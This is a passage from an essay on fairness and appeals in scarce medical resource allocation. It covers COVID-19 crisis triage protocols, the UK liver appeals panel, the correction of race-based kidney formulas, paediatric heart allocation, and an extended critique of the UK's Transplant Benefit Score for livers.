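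The stroke is the easiest to deal with, because a doctor can check E's scans, correct the record and rerun the ranking. The stairs take more judgement, because a specialist has to decide whether E is fitter than the model assumed. The specialist should also ask how fit A was last week, since otherwise A could lose the bed because A's family said nothing.

If someone objects that the gain rule is unjust, the doctor should pass the objection to the medical director who is responsible for the rule, because nobody on the ward can settle it.

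### What the COVID-19 protocols allowed

The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) let patients appeal being refused a bed on narrower grounds than losing one they already had. The University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group allowed appeals on the same narrow grounds in both cases but added an automatic review before anyone lost a bed.

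| | Massachusetts: refusing a bed | Massachusetts: withdrawing one | University of California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | A mistake in the score or the tiebreaker | Anything except an objection to the rule itself | Staff did not follow the policy |
| Who can appeal | Patient, family or clinician | Patient, family or clinician | The treating doctor, or another health worker after consulting the doctor |
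| Who decides | The triage team | At least three members of a separate committee, by majority | A review committee that recalculates the score |
| Time limit | None given | Fast enough not to harm people waiting | Ideally 30 minutes |

Even the narrow appeal could matter a lot to someone like E. Massachusetts adds up to 4 SOFA points for failing kidneys, but no more than 2 if the patient is known to have chronic kidney disease. Suppose staff forgot this limit and gave E a SOFA score of 11 instead of 9. If nothing else counted against E, correcting the mistake would move E from the middle priority group to the top one.

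But the triage team would be checking its own calculations, and people often miss their own mistakes. California's committee is more independent, though a family can reach it only if a staff member agrees to appeal. A hospital could combine the strengths of both plans by letting families appeal directly to someone who had no part in the decision.

Massachusetts said it treated withdrawal differently because it causes more moral concern and depends more on clinical judgement. There is also a practical reason, since a ventilator can keep a patient alive while a committee meets. These reasons don't make refusal a smaller loss, and the line between refusal and withdrawal can look arbitrary to a family. If an ambulance crew put E on a ventilator before a triage officer had calculated E's score, and the score was too high to qualify, Massachusetts would treat removing the ventilator as a refusal.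 E's daughter would have only the narrow appeal, even though she would see staff take the ventilator away.

California's automatic review also covers every decision about a patient who can't speak for themselves and has nobody to speak for them. This protects people who would have no way to make an ordinary appeal. Doctors Hospital of Riverside, a private hospital, adapted the plan in its *Crisis Care Continuum Guidelines* (2021) and kept the automatic review before any withdrawal.

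Neither plan lets anyone appeal against the rule itself while triage decisions are being made. That is sensible when time is so short, but it is fair only if people can challenge the rule elsewhere. They could in Massachusetts, which published its guidance on 7 April 2020 and revised it on 20 April after comments from advocates for disabled people, older people and communities of color. The state revised the guidance again that October, with a disability advocate and the chair of the governor's Black advisory commission now in the working group. The public had only six days to comment on the last draft.

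### The patient who has not been heard

If a review gives E the third bed, A loses it. A's family took no part in the review and may not know it happened.

Rechecking only E would also be unfair to A. Suppose a second doctor estimates E's gain, and the hospital uses the higher of the two figures. If each has an independent error of 5 points, the higher one will on average be 2.8 points too high. That would wipe out nearly all of A's lead, though nobody had learned anything about E. A family could raise the figure further by asking for more opinions.

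When neither estimate is better supported, the hospital should average them. It should also make a second estimate for A and average that with the first. A's figure needs rechecking at least as much as E's, because a patient who comes out narrowly ahead has probably had some luck in the estimate. If the old figure rests on a plain error, such as another patient's blood test in E's record, staff should correct the error and discard that figure instead of averaging it.

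The fairest arrangement is to always recheck the last patient admitted and the first one refused before either gets the bed, even if no one complains. The reviewer should see both records without names and should not know which family objected. Both treating doctors should be able to add missing facts. The result should be final for the night after one round, since every reversal gives the patient who loses the bed a reason to appeal.

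Reviews like this would save few lives when the patients' expected gains are close. If E's chance of survival with a bed turns out to be 39 per cent instead of 35, giving E the bed saves about one more life in every hundred such nights. The stronger reason to correct the mistake is that the hospital told everyone it would follow the gain rule, which gives the bed to E.

The decision is much harder if A is already in the bed. E has a claim to it, but moving A would make A suffer for a mistake about somebody else. The hospital should normally leave A there and give E the next bed. If its published rule already allows staff to move patients when someone else would gain more, the hospital can apply that rule to A after an independent review. E may die before another bed comes free, so the check for mistakes has to come before anyone takes the bed.

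### What a national appeals panel found

Almost nobody has measured what triage appeals achieve, but ten years of figures exist for transplant medicine. In 2011 the UK set up a National Appeals Panel for patients who need a liver transplant but don't meet the standard criteria for joining the waiting list. The complaint in these appeals is that a written rule doesn't fit the patient, which is the same complaint people can make about an AI model.

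A patient's transplant centre makes the appeal. The UK's other six liver centres each have one vote, and an appeal for an adult normally needs four votes to succeed. The panel usually decides within five working days. In a super-urgent case, where the patient may die within hours or days, the other centres have 12 hours to reply. A similar panel for hearts aims to decide within 24 hours, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs in the UK.

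Between 2011 and 2020 the liver panel received 149 appeals and approved 128 of them, or 86 per cent. It declined 19, and doctors withdrew two.

| Appeals | Number | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, super-urgent | 56 | 52 (93%) |
| Adults, less urgent | 83 | 66 (80%) |
| Children | 10 | 10 (100%) |

Of the 118 adults who won, 95 received a liver. Another ten came off the list because their condition had worsened, and at least two died waiting. Among those who had a transplant, 98 per cent were alive after one year and 90 per cent after five.

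The standard criteria had therefore excluded people who could do very well with a transplant. But the approval rate doesn't show that most refusals are wrong, because the panel saw only patients whose own centres chose to appeal. The figures also don't show whether the panel was right to decline 19 people, 12 of whom had cancer, because none of them got a liver through the appeal.

The survival rates are hard to compare with the national ones, which are lower, at about 95 per cent after one year and 83 per cent after five. The national figures are for planned first transplants, while nearly half of the panel's patients had super-urgent ones and a fifth had already had at least one transplant. The panel's patients were also young, with a median age of 39. Nobody knows what happened to the people who might otherwise have received the 95 livers.

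The panel repeatedly approved appeals for some conditions, including acute intermittent porphyria, a rare metabolic disease. When a panel keeps making the same exception, the rule should probably include it. Otherwise a patient's chance of joining the list depends on having a doctor who knows that the panel will approve an appeal. The panel decides only who may join the list, and appeals about a patient's priority on it are a separate proposal.

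### When there is no time to appeal

A rescue team at a collapsed building can't wait 12 hours, or even 30 minutes, to hear an appeal. It can publish its rule beforehand and explain its decisions to the families afterwards.

Both American plans call for a public report after the emergency on what happened to patients and what the hospitals learned. Massachusetts also wants hospitals to track results by race, disability, language and other characteristics. A family also needs information about its own case, including any errors, and the organisation should offer this without waiting for a request, because the family can't ask about an error it doesn't know about.

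Hindsight is the main difficulty in writing such an account, because once everyone knows who died, the choice can look either obviously wrong or unavoidable. The account should therefore separate what the rescuers knew when they chose from what they learned later. It should include what any software recommended, who made the decision, and whether a different choice might have saved the person.

In an invented case, a building collapses and the only rescue team nearby has to choose where to dig first. The fire service might later write to a woman whose father died:

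"At 2.30 our drone picked up sounds from at least three people in the north stairwell and from one person, your father, in the basement. We had one team. Our rule is to go first where we expect to save the most people. The software put the stairwell first, and Captain Ortiz agreed. The team brought three people out alive. When it reached the basement at 5.40, your father had died. The pathologist thinks he lived for about two hours. We assumed rubble had blocked the basement stairs, but we have since looked at the drone's pictures, and the stairs were clear. If we had noticed, we could have sent two people down at once, and they might well have saved him. We are sorry. Someone now checks the pictures as they arrive. You can see the full record and bring anyone you like to go through it with you."

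The three survivors belong in the letter because they are the reason for the choice, but the daughter shouldn't be asked to take comfort from them. The letter should also make clear that the team went to the stairwell first because of the rule, but that nobody went to the basement as well because the pictures were overlooked, and the rule doesn't excuse that mistake.

A hospital writing to E's daughter after E's death could give a more exact figure. Of every 100 patients like E who go without a bed, about 97 die, and a bed would have saved about 32 of them. The chance that a bed would have saved E is 32 in 97, or about one in three. If the hospital later finds that E's chance of surviving with a bed was really 39 per cent, the figure rises to 36 in 97, and the hospital must also admit that E should have had the bed.

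Someone should speak to the family within days, even if the full record takes weeks to assemble. The conversation should come before any press report or public hearing.

### Giving kidney patients their time back

Some errors affect thousands of people at once, none of whom could find the error by checking their own notes. American hospitals use a blood test to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. A formula introduced in 2009 raised the estimate by about 16 per cent if the patient was Black. Adults start to build up waiting time for a donor kidney when they begin dialysis or when their estimate falls to 20, whichever comes first. A test result that gave a white patient an estimate of 18 would give a Black patient of the same age and sex about 21, so only the white patient could start building up waiting time before dialysis.

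The national transplant network banned race-based formulas from its rules in July 2022. In January 2023 it gave hospitals a year to search the records of Black patients on their lists and apply to restore the waiting time they had lost. Hospitals also had to tell all their kidney candidates about the change. By March 2024 more than 14,000 Black patients had regained an average of about two years, the Associated Press reported. One of them, Jazmin Evans, learned from a letter that she should have joined the list in 2015 instead of 2019.

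The network was right not to make patients apply, because the correction then didn't depend on their knowing about it. It was also right to tell the people who would now be further down the list, which is something A would not get from an ordinary appeal.

Still, the correction applied only to people who were on a waiting list, not to those who had died or whose doctors had never referred them for a transplant because their estimated kidney function looked too high. Patients who had seldom seen a doctor might also have no old blood test to prove when they had qualified. When researchers tested the replacement formula, it slightly underestimated kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimated it in everyone else.

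The network could restore waiting time because a place in a queue is only a number, which can be changed later. A hospital that wrongly refused E a bed last month has no similar way to make up for its mistake.

### Moving children up the list for hearts

In the UK, children waiting for hearts have won a change to the rule itself, though it will help only those still waiting. Their longer waits had been public knowledge for years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Nearly a quarter of children waiting for an organ transplant* (2019) stated that young patients waited more than two and a half times as long as adults for an urgent heart, and pointed to the difficulty of finding a donor of the right size.

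The allocation order was part of the reason, as was size. By 2025, hearts from brain-dead donors aged 16 or over went first to urgent and super-urgent adults. Children with the same urgency came next, alongside small adults, even though an adult's heart can fit an older child. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Paediatric Access to Adult Donor Hearts* records that the service removed a limit on the height difference between donor and child in December 2023. This earlier correction was modest, because it applied only to patients at Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital, and only in the non-urgent part of the sequence.

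Doctors at Great Ormond Street then asked for a review of the order. The resulting report, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Fixed-term working group to review the allocation policy of donor hearts* (2025), shows that among patients listed as urgent between 2018 and 2023, 19 per cent of children had died by one year, compared with 12 per cent of adults. The group expected that changing the order would help small children too, because older children who received adult hearts would leave more small hearts for them.

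The group included doctors from adult centres, two heart transplant recipients (an adult and a young person), and the mother of another young recipient. The adult centres supported a change if it would give children fairer access. Their support makes the case for change much stronger, because these doctors were speaking for the patients who stood to lose. But the group thought it would be unfair to put urgent children ahead of super-urgent adults, and it wanted statisticians to model the options first.

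Reform then had to go through a slow approval process. The advisory group for hearts meets twice a year and has two voting lay members, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Cardiothoracic Advisory Group*. A separate committee has to approve any new policy. Meanwhile, doctors and families kept pressing for change, and Parliament debated the issue in late November 2026.

On 2 December 2026 the service announced that suitable adult hearts would go to urgent children ahead of adults from the following week. It expects the number of child heart transplants to rise by a third, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). By then, urgent children were waiting up to five times as long as urgent adults. The decision came 16 months after the working group's report and more than seven years after the service publicised the gap.

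The new order doesn't increase the number of donor hearts, so some adults will wait longer, and a few may die who would have lived under the old order. The News International doesn't make clear whether super-urgent adults will still come first. Every adult on the list should be told this by their own transplant team, who should also estimate how much longer they may now wait and explain why the order changed.

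## A case followed through: how the UK allocates livers

Since March 2018, the UK has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to decide which patient on the waiting list gets the next liver, for most adults. The liver appeals panel has no say in that decision. The score is a close real-world counterpart to the gain rule at E's hospital, and it has been in use long enough to show how it treats the people who lose out. The list had 781 people on it at the end of March 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant.

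### How the score ranks patients

Under the old system, each region's livers went to its own transplant centre, which chose among its patients by need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The new scheme puts patients from all seven UK centres on one list. When a liver becomes available, a computer estimates how long each suitable patient would live with that liver and how long without a transplant. The difference is the patient's score. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if the surgeon declines it, the offer passes to the next patient.

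The original formula used 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 about the patient and 6 about the donor. These include the patient's age, disease and blood tests, the size and number of any tumours, and the donor's age. A patient's score changes from one liver to the next because it depends partly on the donor.

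Many livers never reach this ranking. Super-urgent patients come first. Later in the sequence, the computer sets aside about one liver in ten, at random, for people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, and ranks them by waiting time. When a donor has died because their heart stopped, the liver goes to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 liver transplants between March 2018 and September 2025. The service used the score to place about 2,400 of these livers directly, not counting the first wave of COVID-19, when it suspended the score.

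### How a five-year limit reverses the order

The score doesn't count all the life that a patient would gain. It counts only the first five years, because the designers had good data for that long and no longer, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

Suppose that one liver would suit both Nina, who is 27, and Robert, who is 63. With it, Nina would live for another 32 years on average, and Robert for 14. Without it, Nina would live for 5 years and Robert for 2.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each person's risk of dying stays the same from year to year. Someone who would live for m more years on average can then expect to live this much of the next five:

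m × (1 − e^(−5/m)) years

| | Nina, 27 | Robert, 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next five, with the liver | 4.63 | 4.20 |
| Years lived in the next five, without it | 3.16 | 1.97 |
| **Gain that the score counts** | **1.47** | **2.23** |
| Years lived in total, with the liver | 32 | 14 |
| Years lived in total, without it | 5 | 2.2 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **27** | **11.8** |

Robert gets the liver, although Nina would gain more than twice as many years from it. The score's five-year limit excludes 27 of the 32 years she would live with the liver, but fewer than two of the five she would live without it. Extending the limit to ten years would not change the result, and Nina would overtake Robert only if it were extended to about 14.

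According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, doctors list only people they expect to live for at least five years after a transplant. This is partly why the score, which counts only the first five years, shows little difference in how long patients would survive with a new liver. Narayanan and colleagues put that survival at about 4.5 years for most groups of patients, so the ranking depends almost entirely on how long people would survive without a transplant. In practice, the score works more like a rule of giving livers to the most urgent patients than the official rule of giving them to those who would benefit most.

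There is a decent case for putting Robert first, because he will probably die sooner and Nina has more time to wait for another liver. Ranking by lifetime gain would also have losers, since half of the adults who join the list are about 55 or older and many of them could die waiting behind younger people. But this is an argument for ranking by urgency, and the public was told the scheme ranks by benefit.

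### What Sarah Meredith found out

Sarah Meredith was 31 and had several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. She learned by accident that the score existed and would decide her chances of getting a liver. Her liver doctors did not know the basics of the score, and when she asked the NHS to explain it, staff told her repeatedly that she wouldn't understand. She also found out that her doctors could not override the score and that she could not appeal. The Financial Times reported her story in November 2023, and Narayanan and colleagues summarise it.

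She eventually got her answer from a public online calculator that works out a patient's score, built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. It showed Meredith how strongly the formula favoured older people. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that for patients under 45, "no matter how ill, it is impossible for you to score high enough" to get priority.

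Meredith didn't need to follow the statistics to see how the formula treated someone like her, so the staff who told her she wouldn't understand were wrong about what she needed. With a calculator, a patient can run the auditor's test, changing one fact to see how the score changes. But the score alone doesn't show patients how close they are to an offer, because that also depends on the donor and on everyone else's score. An official calculator could solve much of this problem by also showing the range of scores that had recently led to an offer.

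In 2015, three years before the scheme began, another patient group warned through official channels that the five-year limit "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It pointed out that children and small adults had priority for some livers, while other young adults had to compete with everyone else. The designers kept the limit. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the designers may not have realised how large its effect would be. Even in 2024, a paper about the algorithm mentioned the limit but not its effect on younger patients.

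Official publicity focused on the facts that went into the formula. The problem was what the formula predicted, as with the American tool that predicted cost instead of need.

### The errors with cancer and age

In March 2023, Attia and colleagues reported in The Lancet that the score made an implausible prediction about cancer. If two patients were identical except that one had liver cancer, the formula predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant, which made that patient seem to have less to gain from one. Narayanan and colleagues quote the finding that for most of the scheme's first three years, cancer patients "were rarely allocated livers by the TBS model".

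The scheme used one formula for patients with cancer and another for everyone else, based on different records. The cancer patients in those records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each formula could look reasonable by itself, and the mistake appeared only when researchers ran similar patients through both.

A reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues cites a reply in The Lancet by Raj and colleagues that defended the scheme. The reply pointed out that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify making some cancer patients wait, but it doesn't justify predicting that a particular patient would live longer if they had cancer as well as liver disease.

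NHS Blood and Transplant revised the formulas in October 2022, five months before the Lancet paper appeared. Its monitoring therefore worked, but the correction came four and a half years after the scheme began. In April 2025, patient groups were still asking whether the revision had had the intended effect.

The evidence on age came a year after the cancer paper. Attia, Webb and colleagues modelled the scores of patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit over two decades, filling some gaps with synthetic data. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the formula predicted more benefit for older patients, including some who were not ill enough to qualify for the list, than for many severely ill younger patients.

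This is harder to defend than choosing Robert over Nina. Robert is likely to die sooner, so urgency supports his claim, but it can't justify ranking someone too well to join the list above a younger person in serious danger. The study shows that the five-year limit is probably not the only problem, and that the formula also gives too much weight to age when it predicts who will survive without a transplant. It modelled scores rather than counting deaths, so it doesn't show how many young people died because of the formula.

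### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

The best argument for the scheme is that fewer people now die on the waiting list. The table covers adults for a year after they joined the list, excluding super-urgent patients and those who came off it for other reasons.

| Joined the list (years from March, except the first row) | Had a transplant | Still waiting | Died or became too ill |
|---|---|---|---|
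| March 2014 to March 2017, under the old system | 67% | 17% | 11% |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 16% | 6% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 20% | 12% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 25% | 9% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 26% | 8% |

Across the scheme's first six years, 8.6 per cent of these patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year, compared with 10.9 per cent before. Among nearly 5,800 patients, that is about 135 fewer people. The result is more impressive because, after the first two years, a smaller share of patients got a transplant than under the old system.

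The score doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the UK moved from regional lists to a national one on the same day. That change would have helped very sick patients in regions with few livers even under the old formula. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the new scheme saves more lives but suspect that this is because of the national list or because the new formula measures need better. They doubt that predicting survival after a transplant, which was supposed to be the new formula's main advantage, contributed much. The improvement may also be fading. Of the patients who joined the list between March and September 2023, 12.5 per cent had died or become too ill for a transplant within two years, close to the 12.9 per cent under the old system.

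Critics accept much of this defence. In a joint statement, PSC Support and six other patient organisations acknowledged that fewer people were dying on the list. They complained about who was waiting longer and how the wait affected them. One patient, who was 39 at transplant, waited for more than three years and by the second year could do little but nap on the sofa. Others reported suicidal thoughts. None of this affects the score, because it measures only survival.

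A fall in deaths also doesn't show that the scheme is fair to young adults. If it saved 135 people but could have saved just as many without ranking severely ill young patients below healthier older ones, those young patients would still have a good complaint. The scheme's defenders would need to show that correcting the treatment of age would lead to more deaths, and the figures for the whole list can't show that.

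### The riskier way round the score

Doctors can already help some patients whom the score disadvantages by giving them livers that it does not allocate. PSC Support, which represents people with a bile-duct disease usually diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, calls these livers a lifeline for such patients.

But livers from donors whose hearts have stopped are about twice as likely to fail, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. A young person who gets one may be taking an extra risk to make up for a fault in the formula. Local choice also has no published score for patients to check, so it may favour those whose doctors argue best.

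These decisions are becoming more important. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) shows that the number of brain-dead donors, whose livers the score covers, fell from 785 in 2021/22 to 636 in 2025/26, while the number of donors whose hearts had stopped rose from 612 to 793. These figures include donors of any organ, and surgeons can use fewer of the livers from the second group, but the trend means that fixing the score would improve a shrinking share of the system.

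### What the 2025 review recommended

The service began a formal review of the scheme and asked patients, the public and medical staff for their views. The British Liver Trust published a guide to help patients respond. It compared ranking by need, by survival after a transplant and by benefit, and said plainly that the computer's calculation covers the next five years. A guide like that would have helped Meredith when she first asked about the score.

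The review committee's draft proposed major changes, which PSC Support described in its response of September 2025:

| Problem | What the review recommended |
|---|---|
| Age counts too heavily | Stop using age as an unadjusted variable |
| Patients can't challenge their priority | Introduce an appeals process |
| Patients can't see their score | Provide a calculator |
| The score measures only the risk of death | Base the ranking on need, and include quality of life and other medical facts |
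| Some conditions fit the formula badly | Give them standard extra points within a single system |

The recommendation on need would make the rule more transparent, because the score already measures mostly need. But measuring need by quality of life is difficult, and PSC Support agrees with the review that nobody yet has a well-tested way to do it for these patients. Measuring it this way could also disadvantage people who struggle to describe their symptoms or are reluctant to complain.

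The recommendation on age does not specify a remedy. Narayanan and colleagues discuss three: collecting better data, adjusting the formula so that livers go to a reasonable mix of ages, or removing age altogether. They dislike the last because removing a sensitive fact from a formula often fails to remove the bias, though they admit it is the easiest to explain to the public. Whoever chooses should first publish simulated results for each version, broken down by age.

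Doug Thorburn's committee finished its work by the end of 2025. Thorburn had co-written the paper by Allen and colleagues on the existing scheme, so the committee was not made up only of outsiders hostile to the scheme. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the next phase, putting the changes into practice. Rowe had co-written both studies critical of the score.

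A year later, in early December 2026, the service doesn't appear to have introduced any of the main changes, including a new score, an appeal on priority and an official calculator. Earlier delays are a bad sign. According to PSC Support, the review found that changes agreed more than five years before had still not been made, and the charity asked for better computer systems to prevent this from happening again.

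### Judging the scheme step by step

**Was the rule published?** Most of it was. The public policy sets out the order of offers in detail, but its description of the score leaves out the five-year limit, which Nina would most need to know about. It lists whether a patient is in hospital as a fact that counts, but doesn't say that in May 2023 the service set the effect of this fact to zero for patients without cancer. A reader can learn which facts the computer uses, but not what would raise or lower a score. The patient organisations complained that the weight of each fact was unclear.

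Patients often did not get the real reason. NHS Blood and Transplant's public description, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, says the liver will go to "the patient who will receive the most benefit from it". Nina would naturally assume that this benefit is counted over the rest of her life. If her doctor told her that somebody else would benefit more, the doctor would be repeating the official rule in good faith but giving her a false reason.

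A patient may also wait a long time because their surgeons have turned down livers that the computer offered. Over seven and a half years, 69 patients had 11 or more offers, and one had 34. Someone who asks why they are still waiting should therefore hear how many offers their centre has declined for them, and why, as well as their score.

**Was the probability explained?** The British Liver Trust's guide explains it well in general terms. It calls the predictions a "best guess" and warns that they can't capture differences between people. But the ranking doesn't allow for this uncertainty. The computer calculates scores to five decimal places, so two patients almost never tie, and a difference too small to mean anything can decide who gets a liver. If two patients do tie, the one with the lower registration number ranks higher. Drawing lots between patients with nearly equal scores would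 be fairer.

**Were patients told?** When the scheme began, PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced* told people on the list to expect a letter about it. That was a good start, but one letter can't inform patients who join later, and it is little use if their doctors can't answer questions about it. Each centre should explain the score when it lists a patient and again whenever the patient asks. A letter to Nina might read:

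"Since June, nine livers that could have suited you have gone to people with higher scores. The score estimates how much life each person would gain from a transplant, but it counts only the next five years. If it counted all the years you could gain, you would probably have scored higher than some of them. Without a transplant, we expect about 82 of 100 people like you to be alive in a year, and about 37 in five years. Many of the people ahead of you are likely to die sooner without one. Your age lowers your score, and a national review has recommended changing how age counts. We used your blood tests from 3 November. If you have become more ill since then, we need to hear from you today, because your score may be out of date."

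The figures are invented. The last two sentences matter because the ranking depends on centres sending each patient's latest results, as NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* explains. If a centre sends them late, the computer may rate a patient who is getting worse as healthier than they are.

**Could anyone appeal?** Patients could not appeal against their priority, which was the scheme's worst failure. A surgeon considers whether the patient at the top should accept the liver, but nobody has to consider whether the patients below should have ranked higher. Those patients may therefore have a stronger argument than E that a computer alone decided their case. If it did, UK data protection law would give them a right to contest the decision.

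Patients wait for months, so there is plenty of time to review a score between offers, though an appeal would be impractical during the 45 minutes a centre has to answer an offer. PSC Support is right that patients need to see their scores before they can challenge them.

The service also needs a deadline for answering objections to the rule itself. It corrected the problem with cancer four and a half years after the scheme began. It received the warning about younger patients in 2015 and, more than eleven years later, still has not given their doctors a corrected score.
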